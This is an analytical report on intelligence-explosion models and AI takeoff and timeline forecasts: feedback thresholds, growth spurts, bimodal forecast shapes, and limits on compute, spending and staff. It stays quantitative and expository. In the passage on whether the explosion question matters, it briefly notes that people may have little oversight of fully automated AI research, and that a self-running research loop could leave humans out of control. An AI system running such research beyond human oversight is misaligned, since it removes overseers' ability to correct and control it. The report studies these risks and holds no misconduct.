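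Progress accelerates only slowly when R first passes 1. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 12 months, σ is 1 and improvements take six months to feed back. If R rises to 1.1, Burtsev's formula implies that the pace of progress initially increases by only about 5 per cent a year. After a year, the doubling time would be about 11.4 months, a change very hard to distinguish from the ordinary irregularity of AI progress. The acceleration would become obvious only after it had built up for years, or after R had risen much further.

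Rapid progress is also possible without self-amplification. In the model, a company that doubles its baseline research effort makes faster progress but uses up the easy ideas faster, and R stays the same. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for R to exceed 1. Extra effort can speed up an existing amplification, but the delay τ limits its growth rate to ln(R)/τ, which only a shorter delay or a higher R can raise. With R = 2 and a six-month delay, an extra gain doubles at most once every six months, however much the company spends on research.

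Burtsev concludes that researchers need to estimate the gain and the hardening over successive development cycles to identify a self-amplifying process, since the slope of a benchmark score isn't enough. Ord is more pessimistic, arguing that even a perfect measurement of p over today's range of capabilities can't establish whether growth will be singular, because the blow-up condition also depends on f(A) at every higher level. Ord still counts a p above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as limited evidence against one.

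Rising growth rates are similarly ambiguous. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows at rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in three successive months. If the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase by a factor of about 1,300 in a year but never reach infinity. A power law fitted to the first two rates alone would instead reach infinity when the third month's figure was due.

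Whether progress counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth in a quantity is only linear growth in its logarithm. Taking logarithms doesn't change whether progress is singular, but switching to other measures can. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. This would go to infinity if the system became perfectly reliable at a certain set of tasks, even if it still lacked other abilities that research needs.

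### Bursts that end

If returns change as software improves, progress can accelerate for a while and then slow down. With a fixed stock of chips and instant feedback, the growth equation implies that each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(β(r−1)). The total speed-up therefore depends on how far r exceeds 1 and for how many doublings.

Let β = 1, and suppose r falls steadily from 1.1 to 0.9 over 20 doublings. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the doubling time falls to about eight and a half months halfway through and then rises back to 12. The first ten doublings take about eight years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. If r instead falls from 2 to 0 over the same 20 doublings, progress peaks at 32 times its initial speed, when a doubling takes about 11 days, and the first ten doublings take a little over two years. Progress speeds up and then slows in both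 cases, but only the first counts as a middling outcome under the earlier definition, which allowed between half and twice the time exponential growth would take.

One reason for returns to fall is that AI may help with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. In their example, an AI system depends on two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve the algorithm for only one of them:

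1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that each process accounts for half of the cost. If AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 100 to 55, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Another tenfold improvement lowers the cost only to 50.5, and even infinite efficiency in the second process would only halve the original cost. The spurt stalls unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

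An algorithm can also have little room left for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If these use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, better ones can at most double the speed. They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes far more. Extrapolating from the early gains of AI-assisted research may therefore overstate how much AI will speed up the rest. But growth spurts could still be large, since some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

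Burtsev's simulations combine a rising χ with a nearby limit. χ starts at one half and approaches 1 as AI improves, which strengthens the feedback. The hardening σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x is capability and 1 is the most the current research paradigm can deliver. As x approaches 1, σ goes to infinity and R falls to zero. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. Burtsev also chooses a baseline in which AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys.

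| Recursive gain (a) | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a = 3, R is above 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, so the self-amplifying period ends well before AGI. It still helps bring AGI forward by 11 years. With a = 0.5, R never comes near 1, but feedback still makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier than in the baseline.

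The dates aren't very informative, because Burtsev chose the recursive gain, the shape of the frontier and the path of χ to illustrate different cases rather than estimating them. The pattern is more informative. Arrival times shorten continuously as a increases, with no jump at about 2.8, where R first exceeds 1. So a threshold in the equations doesn't by itself create a gap between slow and fast outcomes.

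A new architecture or training method could also raise the limit and push R back above 1, which would make several bursts possible.

### Which middling outcomes this allows

The knife-edge argument treated p above 1 as a runaway and p below 1 as a slowdown. Changing returns can also produce a burst that ends, and delays can produce super-exponential growth without a singularity. Ord considers the latter the default if AI can accelerate its own progress but can't bring the generation time close to zero. Neither of these outcomes requires a parameter to have one exact value.

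However, these outcomes are intermediate in different senses. The pace can be moderate if r barely exceeds 1 during a burst, or if the process has a generation time of about a year. Growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast, as with the one-month minimum in Solomonoff's model. Ord's result therefore weakens the case for literal infinities much more than the case for a very rapid takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it.

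Progress could also start slowly and then accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is still below the threshold but has been getting stronger.

### Does the explosion question matter?

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that so much should depend on this threshold. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he says that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion, and he suspects that this is the wrong discussion.

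Smith had given a reason two months earlier, in the introduction to a sceptical guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Smith wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be so in most or all of them, so the AI of 2040 is "going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. If that is right, people will have to deal with AI far beyond human ability either way. Even Naam, who thinks the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, expects progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology.

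One reply is that the date and speed of arrival also matter. Arrival in 2040 instead of 2027 would give governments and companies thirteen more years to test systems, write laws and learn from accidents. Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion could bring AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and large job losses faster than society can adapt. They also warn that people may have little oversight of fully automated research, and that a modest lead over competitors could become decisive.

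The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a position between the two. He expects no sudden change even if AI can do every well-defined research task, because people will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. Relying on people for this work also helps them stay in control, so a loop that runs without them could be dangerous even if r were below 1 and progress were slowing down.

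Smith's argument is strongest against treating r = 1 as the boundary between safety and danger. Ord gives a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. There would be no explosion in the mathematical sense, but researchers would make ten years of progress, at the old pace, every year, and a six-month lead would put a developer five years of such progress ahead.

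## When a threshold gives a forecast two peaks

Even a smooth model like Burtsev's, with no jump at the threshold, can produce a two-peaked forecast, because nobody knows how strong the feedback will be. The shape of the forecast depends on how uncertain the forecaster is, how far ahead they are forecasting and where progress stops.

### Four things people call bimodal

Strictly speaking, the two peaks of a bimodal forecast are peaks in its density, the probability per unit of outcome. In debates about AI, people use the word for four different situations:

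- A model can have two kinds of trajectory, as the growth equation does on either side of r = 1. This is a property of the equation and involves no probabilities.
- One person's forecast can have two peaks, because that person thinks a slow outcome and a fast one are both likelier than anything in between.
- Forecasters can fall into two camps. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe a debate split between people who are highly sceptical of an explosion and people who expect extremely rapid gains.
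- A forecast can have one peak and a long tail. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Its authors later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later.

None of these implies the others. Setting r to 1.05 or 0.95 gives different kinds of trajectory, but software takes a fairly similar time to improve a thousandfold in either case. Forecasters can also split into two camps without any of them holding a two-peaked forecast. Cotra (2026) writes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who worry little about AI have come to expect artificial general intelligence soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Someone with that view can be just as sure of a slow takeoff as others are of a fast one.

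### A worked example with a ceiling

How does uncertainty about r turn into uncertainty about outcomes? Let β = 1, so that p = r, and again take the first doubling of software efficiency as the unit of time. Earlier, n doublings took (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) units, with q = 2^(1−r). Setting this equal to a period of T units and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − T(1 − q)) / ln q

or simply n = T if r is 1. Suppose that the forecast covers 8 units, which is four years if the first doubling takes six months. Suppose also that software can improve by at most 15 doublings, or about 33,000-fold.

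| Returns to software research (r) | Doublings after 8 units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 1.05 | 9.2 |
| 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 1.15 or more | 15 (the ceiling) |

The outcome becomes much more sensitive to r as r rises, though nothing unusual happens as r passes 1. Moving from 0.8 to 1 adds 2.3 doublings, while the smaller move from 1 to 1.15 adds 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same point about real forecasts, writing that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

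Now suppose the forecaster's beliefs about r follow a normal distribution centred on 1. The next table compares standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05.

| Doublings after 8 units | Probability, standard deviation 0.2 | Probability, standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 to 7 | 32% | 11% |
| 7 to 9 | 21% | 70% |
| 9 to 11 | 10% | 17% |
| 11 to 13 | 5% | 2% |
| 13 to just under 15 | 3% | 0.3% |
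| 15 (the ceiling) | 23% | 0.1% |

With the wider spread, the forecast has two peaks, one near 6 doublings and a spike of 23 per cent at the ceiling, even though the beliefs about r had only one. Slow outcomes bunch together because n changes little as r falls. Between about 9 and 15 doublings, n changes so quickly with r that each outcome gets little probability. Every r above 1.15 reaches the ceiling, so their probability all falls on that one outcome. With the narrower spread, hardly any probability reaches the ceiling, and the forecast has one visible peak, just below 8 doublings.

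### What moves the peaks

In the example, the least likely outcomes lie just below the ceiling, where r is about 1.14, so a forecaster would be wrong to read the gap between the peaks as the boundary at r = 1. Self-sustaining acceleration with r = 1.05 falls in the middle of the distribution.

The boundary also depends on the length of the forecast. With the standard deviation still at 0.2 and the ceiling at 15, software reaches the ceiling within 5 units of time only if r is above about 1.31, which has a probability of 6 per cent. Over 12 units, an r of 1.05 is enough, and the probability is 40 per cent. Over 20 units, an r of 0.94 is enough, even though research is slowing down at that value, and the probability is 61 per cent. Two people with identical beliefs about r could therefore disagree about whether the future looks bimodal if one is forecasting the next three years and the other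 the next ten.

Raising the ceiling to 30 doublings hardly shrinks the upper peak over 8 units of time. The peak still holds 17 per cent of the probability, because without a ceiling, growth with r above 1.19 would become infinite within that time. But the gap between the peaks becomes much wider.

Uncertainty about the ceiling has the opposite effect. If the ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere from 15 to 45 doublings, the runaway cases spread over that range at less than 1 per cent per doubling, compared with about 17 per cent at the lower peak. The upper peak flattens, and the forecast looks like one peak with a long tail. The spike at 15 doublings came from assuming an exact value for the ceiling, which no forecaster knows.

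### Scales, mixtures and the dip test

The number of peaks can also depend on the axis. Density is probability per year on an ordinary scale and probability per doubling on a logarithmic scale. The doubling from 10 to 20 years contains ten times as many years as the doubling from 1 to 2, so switching from a logarithmic to an ordinary scale makes a peak at 10 years ten times lower relative to a peak at 1 year.

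Suppose a forecaster gives half the probability to takeoffs with a median length of one year and half to takeoffs with a median of ten years. Each half is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of its probability within a factor of 2.2 of its median. On that scale, the forecast has two equal peaks, near one year and ten years, but on an ordinary scale the same forecast has one peak at about six months and a long tail. In the ceiling example, plotting efficiency itself instead of the number of doublings moves the lower peak from about 6 doublings to about 5.

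This forecast is a mixture, meaning a weighted average of two distributions. Forecasters get a mixture when they think one of two theories is true but don't know which, or when they average the forecasts of two camps. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so a forecast based on two theories can still have one peak. The midpoint between the means is a dip only if both curves bend upwards there, and a normal curve bends upwards only at points more than one standard deviation from its mean.

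For example, suppose one theory predicts 6 doublings on average and another predicts 12. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 2, the means are three standard deviations apart and the mixture has two peaks. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 4, the mixture has a single peak at 9, which is not the most likely outcome under either theory. Two peaks are harder to get when the weights are unequal. If the forecaster gives one theory nine times the weight of the other, the means have to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart to produce two peaks.

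Statisticians often check a sample for more than one peak with Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985. The test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to the sample's and measures the largest gap between the two curves. It rejects a single peak if samples of the same size from a uniform distribution would rarely show a gap that large.

A rejection is good evidence against a single peak in whatever produced the sample, but a failure to reject may only mean that the sample is small. The test could detect two camps in a survey of people's best guesses, but it couldn't show that any one person's forecast has two peaks. A modeller can run so many simulations that even a trivial second peak becomes statistically significant, and the result would still describe only the model. The test can also give different results before and after taking logarithms of the data.

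### The simulation by Davidson and Houlden

Davidson and Houlden simulate a software intelligence explosion with uncertain returns and limits. Their scenario begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on.

Software improves according to the standard research equation, except that research input is now L^α C^(1−α), which combines AI labour (L) with computing power for experiments (C). Because C is fixed, the exponent on labour becomes αλ, much as it did under partial automation. Davidson and Houlden define r as αλ/β, which keeps the threshold at 1. Each run draws four values at random.

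| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (αλ/β) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Exponent on AI labour (αλ) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 years |

The first three inputs are log-uniform, which means that each doubling within the range is equally likely. The last is uniform.

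Davidson and Houlden use the equation for one estimate of the initial speed-up. Thirty times as many researchers working in parallel multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't cause the duplication that extra researchers do. Together these give a factor of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave factors between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easy improvements. They based the median for r on past progress and made several adjustments by judgement (see "Estimating returns to software research from past progress").

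Their estimate of the distance to the limits involves the most guesswork. They assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning. With a margin for error, matching human learning would allow a gain of two to six powers of ten. They add four to ten more for ways to beat the brain, such as better data and direct communication between copies. AI companies have recently increased effective training compute, which combines hardware and better software, about tenfold a year, so each power of ten counts as one year of progress.

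r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit, so progress does not stop suddenly there. At the median values, progress accelerates until r has fallen from 1.2 to 1, which happens after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or about two years' worth of progress. The acceleration is mild, since even the first few doublings each take about 97 per cent as long as the one before.

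Davidson and Houlden report how often at least 3 or 10 years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, happens within a short period in the runs. They assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from computing power, so matching 3 years of overall progress through software alone requires 6 years' worth of software progress at the recent rate. The last column below shows what the range of initial speed-ups alone would imply if software progress then continued at a constant pace.

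| Outcome | Simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The headline results are about a 60 per cent chance of fitting 3 years of progress into one year and a 20 per cent chance of fitting in 10. They are almost the same without feedback, because they mostly reflect the assumed initial speed-up. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate roughly offset the runs that slow down. Feedback matters much more over four months, where it doubles the chance of 3 years of progress and accounts for the whole chance of 10. Two-thirds of the runs that fit 10 years of progress into one year do it within four months, so the most extreme outcomes come mainly from bursts.

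On a linear scale, their forecast looks like one peak at the low end with a long tail. They publish the probability of at least a given amount of progress, not a density, so a peak would appear as a steep stretch of the curve. The reported figures put 43 per cent of runs below 3 years of progress in the best year, 39 per cent between 3 and 10, and 18 per cent between 10 and the maximum of 16, or about 14, 6 and 3 percentage points per year of progress. Bands this wide could hide a small second peak.

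On a logarithmic scale, the two upper bands hold about 22 and 27 percentage points of probability per doubling, so the density doesn't fall towards the top. A second peak is still unlikely to be sharp, because the limits that the fastest runs approach are spread over ten years' worth of progress. Davidson and Houlden call their view intermediate between the two camps, and the numbers support that description.

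They repeated the simulation with two changes. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models made almost no difference. Starting from today's AI and automating research gradually raised the probability of 10 years of progress in one year from 18 to 32 per cent, mainly because this version starts with a higher r and more distant limits. They trust the results to one significant figure at most. Their model also leaves out a radical new approach to AI and an early end to progress with current methods, so they think it underestimates both extremes. These omissions could affect the number of peaks, because a forecaster who gave each possibility a substantial probability would add weight at both ends.

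### Published takeoff forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its takeoff model in a way that shows how much a forecast's shape depends on its assumptions. Its *Takeoff Forecast*, published with the scenario, estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, then shortened these times to allow for AI's help. It assumed no growth in computing power. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, only about 20 per cent of their own runs were faster than the *Takeoff Forecast* median.

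The replacement, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), includes growing computing power. The group says this growth makes the model less "binary" than the old one, with lower probability on both very fast and very slow takeoffs. This fits the earlier algebra, in which growing compute keeps research from stalling when r is below 1.

The new model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It estimates whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. In the median case each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, but in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get faster. The model therefore gives substantial probability to both slowing and accelerating trajectories.

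Eli Lifland, one of its developers, published probabilities for the time from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model gave 26 per cent for under one year and 43 per cent for under three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. For comparison, Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gave two sets of probabilities in 2023. One was for the time from AI that can automate 20 per cent of AI research to AI that can automate all of it. The other was for the same step in cognitive work across the whole economy, assuming that advanced AI would need much less training computation than Davidson expected.

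| Forecast | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, AI research | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Davidson, whole economy, less training | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% | 40% (over 3 years) | |

The rows measure different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable, but their shapes are informative. In Lifland's forecast, the probability per year falls from 30 percentage points in the first year to 15 a year over the next two. In one of Davidson's forecasts it stays level and then falls, and in the other it falls throughout. None of these forecasts shows a gap in the middle, but three or four numbers can't rule one out, and most surveys collect no more than that. Answers can also depend on the question format. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose forecasts differed greatly depending on whether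 they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

Some peaks come from the way forecasters adjust a model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, added the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also capped the length of the takeoff in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. A quarter of simulations also had a minimum of six months. Taken literally, these rules would put spikes at exactly six months and two, five and ten years, and those spikes would not be evidence about r.

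The group's newest forecast is faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Individual forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. The update was published in November 2026, before the first milestone had arrived, so each forecaster must give at least as high a chance that the two milestones will arrive less than 14 months apart.

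In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions this step. People who expect slower progress usually argue that an AI superhuman at AI research would still need data from other fields before it could outperform experts there, and faster AI research is no evidence against that. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), presents a model of how much such a bottleneck could matter. The model separates the skill of making small experiments work at scale from the harder-to-measure skill of judging whether the results have real value. If both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If judgement improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

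The two dates are 20 months apart. Someone might give each assumption a 50% chance and put a normal distribution with the same standard deviation around each date. Their forecast would have two peaks only if that standard deviation were less than 10 months.

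## The claim that advanced AI comes by about 2030 or much later

The argument about when advanced AI will arrive starts from the resources people put into AI research. 80,000 Hours first published its version in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. It counts a system as AGI if it does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and argues roughly as follows:

1. AI has improved quickly because computing power and the research workforce have grown quickly.
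2. Neither can keep growing at today's rates much past 2030.
3. AI might start to speed up its own development before then.
4. If it doesn't, progress will slow, and each later year will have a smaller chance of producing AGI.

80,000 Hours expects the outcome to become clear between about 2028 and 2032.

### Can the inputs keep growing?

The supply of AI chips is growing fast, though more slowly than a few years ago. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI says some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Growth in total capacity has slowed more gently. Epoch AI put it at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li (2026),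 in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts it at 2.6-fold for the latest year. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so growth in raw computing power understates the growth in usable AI labour.

The supply of AI chips has grown faster than total chip production because AI chips have taken a growing share of it. 80,000 Hours says that they already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, so that share can only double once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. Even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines for world chip output to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30 per cent more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a little over 50 per cent a year.

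AI could reach the limit before 2030 on these figures. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips improve by 30 per cent a year, AI will need about 1.9 times as much factory capacity each year. If total capacity grows by 20 per cent a year, AI's share would go from half to all of it in about a year and a half. Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, gives a lower share of around a third, but this is a share of the company's whole revenue. Starting from a third, the same calculation gives a little over two years.

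The leading AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's total AI computing power for a while if they take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the top companies still don't use much of the world's supply. But if companies held a quarter of the supply, and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would hold all of it in about three years.

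Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Three more years of fourfold growth would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to over $2.5 trillion. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown more slowly. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that it has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is growth of less than 60 per cent a year.

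Customers could still pay for a large expansion. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. 80,000 Hours puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $100 billion a year and says its growth has sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. If revenue reached trillions of dollars, chipmakers could afford many more factories, since TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years.

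Electricity is probably a weaker limit than chips. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At current sales rates, AI chips would use at least 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would need 40 per cent. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks companies could pay two or three times as much for it.

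The research workforce is harder to measure, because AI companies also employ people who sell products. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would have about 300,000 by 2033. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then.

Premise 2 therefore looks sound, but the date could easily be wrong by a few years in either direction.

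### Speed-up or slowdown

The claim that progress must either speed up or slow down is less secure, because the two effects could partly cancel. 80,000 Hours estimates that slower growth in both compute and staff would make two years of progress take five to seven years, which is about 30 to 40 per cent of today's pace. If AI doubled that slower pace, progress would run at about 60 to 80 per cent of today's rate, so it would neither accelerate sharply nor stall.

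Some people expect a much stronger effect. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Whether the feedback is strong enough for this has to be measured (see "Measuring the feedback inside AI companies").

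### The chance of arrival per year

How much does a slowdown in inputs lower the chance of AGI in a given year? Let x be the level of effective compute (hardware and software combined) in powers of ten, and suppose that AGI arrives when x reaches a certain level, which nobody knows. If f(x) is the probability that a forecaster gives to each power of ten, then

chance per year = f(x) · dx/dt

The chance that advanced AI arrives in a given year is therefore the number of powers of ten by which AI developers increase inputs that year, multiplied by f, the probability of arrival per power of ten. If arrival is equally likely at every power of ten within some range, f is constant over that range and the chance per year is proportional to the growth rate of inputs.

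80,000 Hours multiplies a fourfold annual increase in training compute by a threefold annual gain from better algorithms to get 12-fold growth in effective compute, or roughly one order of magnitude a year. Suppose AGI needs up to ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had at the end of 2026, with each order of magnitude equally likely to be the one that suffices. At today's pace, AGI then has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each year. The table compares a sudden fourfold slowdown at the start of 2030 with one spread in equal steps from 2030 to 2034.

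| | Sudden slowdown | Gradual slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in each year, 2027 to 2029 | 10% | 10% |
| Chance in 2030 | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Chance in 2032 | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Chance in each year from 2034 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Total chance by the end of 2034 | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Median date | End of 2037 | Late 2032 |
| Last possible year | 2057 | 2051 |

Both forecasts have a high plateau until 2030 and then a long, low tail, with no second peak. But their medians differ by five years, so it matters a good deal whether growth slows abruptly or gradually. 80,000 Hours expects a gradual slowdown, and its figures imply that growth slows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, a little less than in the table.

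These are the chances as of the end of 2026. Someone who reaches 2030 without AGI would know that the lower requirements were wrong. In the sudden case, the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that AGI hasn't arrived yet, falls from 12.5 per cent at the start of 2029 to 3.6 per cent a year later. It then rises slowly to 5.6 per cent at the start of 2040, because fewer possibilities remain.

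A possible speed-up makes the early peak taller. Suppose there is an even chance that AI's contribution to research raises growth to three powers of ten a year from 2028, and that otherwise the sudden slowdown happens. The chance of AGI arriving is then 10 per cent in 2027, 20 per cent in both 2028 and 2029, 16 per cent in 2030 and only 1.25 per cent a year after that. About two-thirds of the probability falls before 2031, and the rest is spread over 27 years. A forecaster could fairly summarise this as "by about 2030 or much later", although there is no later peak.

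The scenario probabilities in the 80,000 Hours guide have a similar shape. The guide gives very roughly 40 per cent to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent to a medium scenario ending before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else, and warns that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points. If the first scenario runs to the end of 2029, it averages about 12 percentage points a year and the medium one averages 5. The remainder averages about 1 a year if it covers three decades.

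### What would produce a second peak

A second peak appears only if f(x) or the growth rate rises again after the slowdown. The function f(x) can rise again if a forecaster has a particular requirement in mind, so a single-peaked belief about the requirement can produce a forecast with two peaks. Suppose the best guess is that AGI needs a million times as much effective compute as at the end of 2026, with a normal distribution around that guess and a standard deviation of two powers of ten. With the sudden slowdown, the yearly chance of AGI is 4.4 per cent in 2029, drops to 1.8 per cent in 2030 and climbs to 5 per cent around 2041, when effective compute reaches the best guess.

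The gradual slowdown almost removes the second peak. The yearly chance reaches about 9 per cent in 2031 and 2032, falls to 5 per cent by 2034 and stays near that level for several years. A two-peaked forecast of dates therefore needs both an abrupt slowdown and a requirement that probably lies well beyond it.

Growth in inputs could also recover, for example if AI automated enough of the economy to build chips and power stations much faster. If this restored today's growth in 2040, the chance per year in the sudden case would jump from 2.5 back to 10 per cent. But nobody knows when such a recovery would start. If it were equally likely to start in any year from 2035 to 2054, the second peak would be low, at less than 5 per cent a year around 2040.

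A possible later breakthrough adds a second peak to the forecast only if there is some reason to expect it around a particular date. 80,000 Hours notes that advances as fundamental as deep learning have come about once a decade. If the next one has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each year that it hasn't yet happened, the probability that it arrives in a given year is highest in the first year, at 10 per cent, and falls to 9 per cent in the second and about 8 per cent in the third.

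### Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks the trends don't lead to AGI by 2030. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for such work, and asked when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. With steady exponential growth, it would take seven to eight years. But very fast growth rarely lasts. After inflation, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil therefore assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30 per cent with every doubling, so each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last.

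In a separate estimate comparing computers with brains, Erdil expected AI at first to need at least as much computation as a person for the same work, because its cost advantage shrinks on tasks that human brains do well. If current trends in chip prices continue, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

Erdil also doubted that AI research could speed up on its own, since it needs experiments and real-world data as well as thinking. The acceleration would come later, from automation across the whole economy. This could create a second peak in a forecast of when explosive economic growth begins. It gives much less reason to expect one in a forecast of when full automation arrives, because on Erdil's account most of the automation has to happen before the acceleration.

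Events since then have partly gone against this case. 80,000 Hours reports that revenue growth has risen instead of slowing as expected, though its figures cover AI companies and not Nvidia. Erdil's own forecast has also become more aggressive. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that in November 2026 Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, gave the explosion more than 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to need a plan.

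Erdil's two numbers fit an early peak with a long tail. If an explosion would bring full automation soon afterwards, they imply about 10 percentage points of probability a year until 2029 and fewer than 3 a year from then until 2040. They allow a second peak in the 2030s but don't require one.

### Ord's broad timelines

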